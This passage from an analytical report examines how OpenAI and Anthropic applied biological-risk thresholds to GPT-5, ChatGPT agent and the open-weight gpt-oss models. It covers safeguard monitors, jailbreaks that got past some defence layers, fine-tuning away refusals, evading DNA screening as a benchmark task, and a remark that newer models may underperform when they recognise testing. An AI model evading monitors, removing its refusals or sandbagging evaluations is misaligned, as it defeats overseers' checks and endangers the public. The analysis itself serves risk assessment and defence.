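OpenAI also ran a trial with novices. A contractor recruited people with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology, and each took two one-hour quizzes, one on abrin (a toxin) and one on anthrax. They could use ChatGPT agent for one quiz but only ordinary resources, such as search engines, for the other. Average scores on the abrin quiz were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

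OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the effect was bigger than that. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values this close to 1 are evidence against a large effect, because the same test run in the opposite direction would give about 0.05 and 0.01. A moderate effect is still possible, since the abrin difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation and the margin of error extends past half a standard deviation.

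A bigger limitation of the trial as evidence about the threshold is that a low result could mean that the model had little useful information to give, that it refused to help, or that an hour was too short. Participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reports the exercise as a test of its safeguards. Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 used models without safeguards and gave participants up to two days, so its result does not contradict OpenAI's.

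### GPT-5 scores much like o3

GPT-5 is a system of several models. A router sends easy requests to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the High designation to gpt-5-thinking in nearly the same words that OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent.

By then, OpenAI had built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, to avoid questions whose answers are already online. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changed several steps of any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about errors for each procedure. Of the models tested, gpt-5-thinking scored highest, but only one percentage point above o3, and SecureBio's results were just as close.

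| SecureBio test | Human experts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Human pathogens | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular biology | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| World-class biology | Not given | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Long virology design task* | Not given | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| Designing DNA fragments* | Not given | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| The same, while evading screening* | Not given | 0.493 | 0.579 |
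| Laboratory automation* | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

*Versions without safety training.

Most of the differences are small, and each model scores higher on some tests. SecureBio concluded from its own questioning that the two models had broadly similar capabilities. Grok 4, from the rival developer xAI, scored close to gpt-5-thinking on human pathogens and on a text-only version of the virology test, and higher on molecular biology. OpenAI was therefore not the only developer whose model beat most experts on these tests.

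SecureBio found that the version of gpt-5-thinking without safety training scored 42.9% on the human pathogens test, almost 11 points below the ordinary version. The gap may exist because the two versions dated from different days in July, or because removing the training reduced the model's skill. Either way, testers cannot assume that removing safety training before a test will show the most a model can do.

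In the same cards, OpenAI placed both models below High on the two other risks it tracks, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of 18 easy hacking challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. It expected the model to give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. These results are better evidence than Anthropic's that frontier models reached the biological threshold first, because OpenAI had a defined cyber threshold, which Anthropic lacked when it released Opus 4.

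### The safeguards

OpenAI expected that anyone using the agent to try to make a biological weapon would need its help repeatedly over weeks or months. Like Anthropic, it therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. It sorted biological content into three categories: help with weapons, which has almost no legitimate use; high-risk dual-use help, such as detailed assistance with modifying a pathogen; and general explanations. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help with high-risk dual-use requests.

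This training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time on prompts written by specialists trying to defeat it, and 96.9% of the time on risky prompts resembling those of real users. Automated monitors had to catch the remaining unsafe answers. o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI did not treat as High, scored 77.9% and 90.5%.

The monitors check all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, what the agent sends to its tools and its answers. A fast classifier first flags conversations about biology. A slower reasoning model then categorizes the flagged content and determines whether the user may see it. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biological content. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a difficult set that included jailbreaks which had fooled an earlier version. About 35% of what it flagged in that set was harmless. OpenAI accepted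 these false positives in order to miss less dangerous material.

OpenAI also scans conversations for users who seem to be trying to make a weapon. It can ban them, looks for people who return under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. In a trial, it ran two days of its own testers' traffic through this process, and staff reviewed and banned every active tester. The trial shows that OpenAI can spot people who ask many dangerous questions in a short time, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch someone who asks a few questions a week from several accounts.

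Outside testers found weaknesses in the agent's safeguards before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute discovered seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and got past some layers of defence but never all of them. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Even so, it found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

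OpenAI was building a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking help with weapons. Its later plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, makes trusted access for defenders the first of five pillars. With GPT-5, OpenAI also adopted a new way of training models to handle sensitive questions, which it calls safe-completions. The model gives as much help as it safely can, often a general answer, where an older model would have either complied or refused outright.

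### Why the agent and not o3

Before July 2025, OpenAI could say that its models were safe to release because they could not do enough harm. It could no longer rely on that claim with ChatGPT agent, so it argued that safeguards would stop users from using whatever dangerous ability the model had.

This change matters a great deal for published weights because the monitors, bans and vetting do not apply to a downloaded model. If a model is safe only because of these measures, its developer cannot cite them to justify publishing the weights. OpenAI therefore needed a different argument for its gpt-oss models, whose weights it published in the same week that it released GPT-5.

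OpenAI had released o3 in April without a High designation. If the agent and GPT-5 perform much like o3 on the biological tests, and OpenAI cannot rule out that they have reached the High threshold, it is hard to see how it had ruled this out for o3. The agent's ability to search and combine sources explains some of the difference in classification, but o3 could also browse, and GPT-5 scored almost no higher than o3 on SecureBio's tests.

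OpenAI's point about accumulation is a partial answer. If ability rises gradually, the models on either side of any line a company draws will look alike. The readiness of the safeguards may also have influenced the date. OpenAI had been working on them for more than a year and had announced in June that a designation was coming. On either explanation, the designation is poor evidence that something dangerous first became possible in July 2025. The June warning and the launch of the safeguards show when OpenAI was no longer willing to rely on the claim that its models lacked the ability.

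### The Wall Street Journal's report of July 2026

Some evidence of how the safeguards had performed emerged in late July 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that some had received usable answers. According to Pearl's *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that employees thought a high-school biology student could have followed some of the instructions.

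OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, and poisoning one person is much less severe than the mass casualties that the threshold is about. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* adds that OpenAI's systems blocked the majority of the requests. Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder has them continuing from that summer onwards. Both attribute the answers to ChatGPT without specifying the model, so it is unclear whether they came from gpt-5-thinking, which had the safeguards for High models, or from another model in the product.

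OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the users to the authorities, though American law did not require it to. The company said it refers cases to law enforcement when it sees a credible real-world danger, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. A spokesperson also said its protections had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals also blocked health researchers.

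If the report is right, individual dangerous answers did reach users. This does not refute OpenAI's safety case, which rests on stopping someone who needs help over weeks or months, because a ban can still interrupt such a person. It does show that the case depends on OpenAI finding these users in time, and nobody could have looked for them if the model had been published.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. The Decoder mentions this in one sentence, without saying which rating changed, by how much or why, and Pearl's account omits it. OpenAI's reported replies are about the answers to users and do not explain the change.

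OpenAI's published designations do not show a lowered rating. Its card for GPT-5 still listed gpt-5-thinking as High in biology at the end of May 2026, and *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (Vivek, 2026) reports the same designation for the later GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI may have lowered a different internal rating, such as its estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards. It may also have lowered the biological rating without updating the card, then returned to High for later models. The public evidence does not show which happened, and reconciling the Journal's account with the published designations would require knowing what its sources meant by a risk rating. A lower estimate of the remaining risk would not support publishing the weights, because it would still depend on the safeguards, whereas a lower biological rating would mean that, at least for a time, OpenAI did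 not think the biological threshold was a reason to withhold GPT-5's weights.

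## August 2025: OpenAI tests and publishes the gpt-oss weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Two days later it released GPT-5 without publishing the weights, and treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b against the same threshold and concluded that the model was below it. This is the clearest case of the biological-risk threshold in use, because OpenAI applied one policy to an open model and a closed one in the same week.

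GPT-5 is weaker evidence than gpt-oss that biological thresholds affect whether OpenAI publishes a model's weights, because OpenAI sells access to its best models and would probably have kept GPT-5's weights private anyway. OpenAI did want to publish gpt-oss, and it first tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion parameters but fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both work only with text and carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. On general tests of reasoning and coding, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, the smaller of the two closed reasoning models that OpenAI had released in April.

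### Why published weights cannot carry the safeguards

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against misuse and security against theft for a model rated High. Publishing the weights removes both, because OpenAI cannot monitor or ban users who run their own copies, and security against theft has no purpose once the weights are public.

An open-weight model keeps only the safeguards in its weights, which are its training to refuse and any gaps in its knowledge that the developer created by filtering the training data. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to get past the refusals.

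OpenAI could launch GPT-5 as a High model once its safeguards were ready. If it had also rated gpt-oss High, it would have had almost no safeguards to add and would probably have had to withhold the weights.

Open weights also require a different test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are useful for judging ordinary use, but an attacker would modify the model, so the developer has to judge the weights by what a capable adversary could modify them to do.

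### A lower bar for open models

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, turned this reasoning into a general rule. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) holds that an open model crosses the same misuse threshold as a closed one at a lower level of capability at release. If the threshold is T on some scale and a well-resourced user can raise a model's score by g through further training, the open model crosses the threshold when its score at release reaches T − g.

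Tse and colleagues would lower the bar for two further reasons. Nobody controls where people run an open model or what they connect it to. Publication also gives the model to every kind of user at once, including ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. These groups can help one another. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer applying a threshold about novices therefore cannot assume that the novice has to modify the model alone.

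The framework gives no figure for how much lower the bar should be. It recommends an overall judgment that also considers how well society could withstand the harm, for instance whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. Because such defenses can change, the same model could be acceptable to publish in one year and not in another.

They sort releases into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model in full, but only if the risk stays acceptable for modified versions too. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should restrict access or release in stages, and for a red-zone model it should suspend the release. Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because the developer of a closed model could sell it to the public with monitoring and access controls. Z.AI's business is publishing open models, so it had a commercial reason to want a lenient rule, which gives some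 weight to its support for a stricter one.

OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss, more than a year earlier, covers part of this. The company kept the High threshold unchanged but added the g by training the model further before comparing it with the threshold.

### The worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on it. To simulate the attacker, OpenAI made three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one that no longer refused requests, one with additional training in biology and web browsing, and one with additional training in hacking. It has not released any of them.

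OpenAI compared the results with those of four other models. One was a version of its closed model o3 without refusals; OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. The other three were open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Qwen3 Thinking from Alibaba. OpenAI ran four biological tests of its own. The table gives the results for the version of gpt-oss with extra biological training.

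| OpenAI's test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written questions on the stages of making a weapon | About 20% | Lower | Within the noise of all three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |

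The model beat the expert baseline on the long written questions. On ProtocolQA, it still scored below the experts even though OpenAI had added training to address that weakness. No model reached the baseline on TroubleshootingBench.

OpenAI and SecureBio also ran four of SecureBio's question sets, on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and world-class biology. They used only the 101 virology questions that need no images. On average, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. SecureBio's wider assessment included long design tasks and manual questioning. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth" in that assessment.

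The published accounts differ slightly on whether gpt-oss or o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and put it one point ahead of o3. The model card, which covers the released version, ranks o3 first but gives no margin. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports a 1.2-point lead for the closed model and notes that the best models came within five points of the experts.

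Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing to answer. The extra training thus seems mainly to have exposed ability that gpt-oss already had. On the long written questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing that version would have revealed none of this ability.

The study may still underestimate what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because OpenAI had little specialist data, used simple software tools, and did not try to restore the knowledge it had filtered out. If so, the model was closer to High than it appeared. OpenAI also gave the three open competitors no extra training, so it may have underestimated them too. In that case, gpt-oss added less to what was already available than it appeared to.

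Biology was also where gpt-oss came closest to a threshold. The hacking version did no better than o3, which OpenAI considered well below High for hacking, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI did not build a worst-case version for AI self-improvement because it thought the model was too far from High for extra training to matter. These results support the claim that frontier models reached the biological limit before those for hacking and self-improvement.

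### METR's review

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

METR reviewed how OpenAI trained and tested the worst-case model, but not whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR removed a reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. The review is a useful check on OpenAI's method, but it is not an independent verdict on the release.

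METR made 17 recommendations, marked six as urgent, and counts five of those six as implemented. For example, OpenAI stated its assumptions about the attacker's resources and corrected a version of ProtocolQA that made models look more capable than they were.

METR's main criticism concerned the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI had published no such criteria and had not even said which expert baselines a model would have to beat. o3 had already exceeded the experts on all of OpenAI's four biological tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought a model's score on that test might decide its classification. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would have left a major gap.

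OpenAI first answered that it decides by "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

Fixing a threshold in advance is a good way to stop a developer from moving it after seeing the scores. But outsiders who cannot see the threshold have to trust that the developer did not move it. METR suggested publishing the criteria, or at least sharing them with outside reviewers, before any test that uses them.

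OpenAI's test also assumes an attacker with limited resources. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider one with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up need not intend any harm. OpenAI's test does not cover this kind of help between groups of users, which Tse and colleagues describe.

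### Two grounds for publishing

OpenAI gave two reasons why it could publish gpt-oss. First, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. Second, OpenAI thought the release was unlikely to significantly advance what people could already do in biology with open models.

Neither ground implies the other, since a model could be below High and still be far ahead of every other open model, or be above High and add almost nothing to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues say they gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because OpenAI could do so little once the model was published.

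The evidence on marginal risk is fairly good but not uniform. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, however, even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than its open competitors. This matters because the test covers hands-on knowledge from procedures that are not online, which a novice is more likely to lack than published facts. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

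OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. When Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared, the company added them to the comparison and found that gpt-oss no longer stood out. The new models strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

### How small steps add up

If developers compare each new open model only with the best existing one, the permitted level of risk can rise without limit. Suppose each new model scores three points higher than the previous best, and everyone regards three points as insignificant. After ten releases, open models score 30 points higher, though nobody considered any single increase significant. When several companies publish models, each can truthfully cite another's latest model as its baseline.

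The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk before making any marginal comparison. Wallace and colleagues also warn in their own study that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical without any single clear jump, so developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

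The best answer to this objection is that OpenAI also considered whether the model reached High, a threshold it defines by comparison with the tools of 2021. Later releases cannot change that baseline, so as long as models must also pass this fixed test, a series of small increases cannot take open models past the threshold. Tse and colleagues also propose periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

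The marginal argument is often correct about how much risk a release adds. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one denies them very little, while it does deny researchers and companies the benefits of having it. But a model that adds little risk to what is already available can still be unsafe.

The fixed test works only if it stays fixed, so METR's complaint applies here too. Without published criteria, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company applied the same standard to o3, gpt-oss and GPT-5. The policy also brings back comparisons with rivals at a later stage. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a High model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI tells it to consider, among other things, the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned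 with threats from advanced AI, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", criticising the separate clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a competitor's release.

That clause would be hard to use for open weights because OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and a published model has few safeguards to compare. OpenAI might argue that its refusals are harder to remove, but it could not cite monitoring or vetted access. It did not need the clause for gpt-oss, which it had rated below the High threshold.

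### The distance between gpt-oss and the High models

With extra training, gpt-oss-120b performed at about the level of o3 or somewhat below. ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI did treat as High, also performed much like o3 on many of the biological tests. On SecureBio's four question sets, gpt-5-thinking scored within five points of o3. The test conditions differed, so the scores don't give an exact gap between gpt-oss and GPT-5, but they suggest one of a few points on the question sets. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide on some of their tests.

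Those averages do not capture some differences. ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at finding and combining sources. gpt-oss cannot read images, so it is less useful for laboratory problems that a person has to see. It is also unreliable about facts. In OpenAI's tests without browsing, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. On questions about people, it gave wrong answers 49.1% of the time, compared with 36.1% for o4-mini. An expert would catch many such errors, but the High threshold concerns novices, who might not.

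OpenAI also seems to have applied different standards of proof to GPT-5 and gpt-oss. It treated GPT-5 as High only as a precaution. It reported that gpt-oss did not reach High, but did not say whether it could rule out that level of capability. One would expect more caution about the open model, because OpenAI cannot recall the weights once it has published them.

OpenAI can reply that it had o3 as a reference point. It had judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss did no better overall even after the extra training. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on o3 being safely below the threshold. METR describes o3 as close to it, and OpenAI had just given the High label to two models that scored little better. If o3 should have been High as well, the absolute ground for publishing gpt-oss is much weaker, and the decision rests mostly on the marginal comparison with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.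 The two grounds together make the release defensible, but the absolute one would not have been convincing alone.

This narrow gap left little room for a stronger open model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as making models resistant to harmful retraining. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and cybersecurity. To justify publishing a successor to gpt-oss on the same absolute ground, OpenAI would have to keep it less capable than either model in those two fields, even after an attacker had trained it further.

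## Trials, misuse cases and revised thresholds: had the line really been crossed?

When Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their biological safeguards in 2025, nobody had published a large trial of novices using AI models in a real laboratory. One that included some of the safeguarded models was under way that summer, and its results appeared in February 2026. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had also rewritten its thresholds and published examples of scientists using Claude for risky biological research.

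### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use language models as well. The trial ran for eight weeks from late June 2025, with 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or guidance on which materials to use.

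The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. Participants had access to Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from the day of its release, so the trial included two of the models that developers had treated as having crossed their biological-risk thresholds.

Together, the five tasks represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Staff judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

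This null result settles little because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, at which nine or ten people in the group using models could be expected to finish. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the models being either a large hindrance or a large help.

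Other measures suggest that the models helped modestly. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of conventional significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People who get further in eight weeks might well finish if given more time.

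The researchers then pooled all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They added this analysis after the fact to get around the low completion rates, so the central estimate is only suggestive. The upper end of the interval is more useful, because it makes average gains much above 2.6 times seem unlikely for similar novices and models.

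The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one process. A real attempt would be harder, with or without a model. But models have improved since mid-2025, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The trial counts against dramatic claims about how much the designated models could help novices. But it does not show that the models gave novices little real help, so it does not refute the claim that they had reached the biological threshold. The policies do not define "significant" or "meaningful" help, so they leave open whether a gain of 1.4 times qualifies.

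### Larger gains at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems to be solved on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one task, either with or without models.

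| Study | Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology questions (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DNA fragment task (coding) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
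| Zhang and colleagues | Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The laboratory figures show the share of people who succeeded, and the computer figures show average scores. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception, the long virology task, is hard to interpret because the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper and accidentally left out part of the instructions. On virology and human pathogens, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet.

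Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is an odds ratio, which here is larger than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is an ordinary ratio, so the two studies' results are somewhat closer than their headline figures suggest, though still far apart.

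The gap probably exists mainly because a model can do much of the computer work itself. On molecular biology questions, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. A novice can therefore gain by passing on the model's answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score better. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the steps and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

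The laboratory results don't divide neatly between knowledge and manual skill, though. Models helped most clearly with cell culture, which people usually learn from a mentor at the bench. They did not raise the completion rate for assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right sequences and materials. Participants who used models first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the correct ones because the models often got these choices wrong. A better model could fix these errors of knowledge.

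Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The figure supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because the tasks were test questions, not requests for a weapon, and participants who did not mention a problem may never have asked for anything that a safeguard should block. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections.

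### From uplift to expected harm

Neither study measured harm. Anterola and colleagues connect the two by defining expected harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. P is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each term is the chance of getting through one stage after passing all the earlier ones.

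Suppose an attack has one stage that depends on knowledge and three practical stages, A, B and C. There are 10 attempts a year, and each success does 1,000 units of harm. These numbers are invented.

| | Knowledge | A | B | C | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0010 | 10 |
| Help with knowledge only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0018 | 18 |
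| Practical stages twice as likely | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0080 | 80 |

The model in the second row removes most of the knowledge barrier, yet attempts still fail more than 99.8% of the time. Even perfect knowledge would raise the chance of success to just 0.002. The model in the third row looks much less impressive, and every practical stage is still more likely to fail than to succeed, but it multiplies the overall chance of success by eight. Small gains at several stages compound, which is one reason to take a modest average effect in a laboratory seriously.

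The reassuring result for knowledge depends on the starting numbers. If the knowledge stage had begun at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same help would have multiplied the total by 18, although success would have ended up just as rare. A low starting point is plausible for a true novice. Whether a rare success is tolerable depends on h, the harm per success. If h is a million units, the second row adds 8,000 units of expected harm a year. A model might also encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled in the second row, expected harm would be 36 instead of 18.

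Release conditions are one more multiplier, set at 1 for a public API. If publishing the weights had a factor of 3, again an invented figure, the 8 units that knowledge help adds would become 24. If access for vetted users had a factor of 0.1, the 8 units would become 0.8. A developer could therefore accept a model as a closed product and reject it as an open one without changing its view of what the model can do.

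Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely too heavily on the practical barriers. At some stages an attacker can choose between several routes, which makes success more likely than with any single route. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The barriers are also weakening as AI systems begin to design biological molecules and laboratories automate more of their work. The researchers call the present reassurance time-limited and want it monitored.

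### Why nobody can put a number on the line

Anterola and colleagues proposed a measurable threshold for cyberattacks, which a model crosses once it can sometimes complete a full simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. They could not do the same for biology because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to estimate N, P or h, or against which to check a forecast.

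The available tests don't fill the gap. Models already score about as high as possible on written questions about planning an attack. The virology test can still measure improvement, since the best models score about 52%, but it covers only part of the process. Uplift trials come closest to covering the whole process, but Anthropic runs its own and outsiders cannot repeat them.

The researchers therefore only describe what a numerical threshold would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with margins of error, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. The threshold might trigger if, at the 90th percentile of those scenarios, the model more than doubled an attacker's chance of success. The gain would have to come from the stages that currently stop attackers, because models have already made most of the possible gains in planning.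 Nobody has yet collected these estimates.

### Weak tests and the case for acting anyway

Hong and colleagues argue that developers' tests may overstate how much models help novices, because experts write the questions in technical language that novices would not use. The computer study's results support part of this criticism, since novices often scored lower than the models they were using and so did not get the full benefit of the ability that benchmarks measure.

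Developers' own trials with people are small. In figures that Anterola and colleagues collected from Anthropic's uplift trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' raw scores on a protocol by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Without confidence intervals, both the rise and the reversal could be noise. Newer models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform below their real ability.

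Anthropic accepts much of this. In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company concedes that evaluations give only ambiguous evidence of dangerous use and says it acted anyway out of caution. Zhang and colleagues would go further and put the burden of proof on developers and governments, who would have to either show that deployed models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger guardrails before making such models widely available.

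The best argument for acting early is that proof takes a long time. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By the end of that month Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the most careful evidence available covered models that were already out of date. A developer that waited for a clear answer about each model would always have newer models in public use by the time it acted.

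This is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't establish when to lift them. If high scores cannot show that a model is dangerous and new models no longer get low scores, doubt alone will place every future model above the threshold. A precautionary rule should specify what evidence would remove the doubt, especially when that doubt can prevent a release.

### Anthropic rewrites its thresholds

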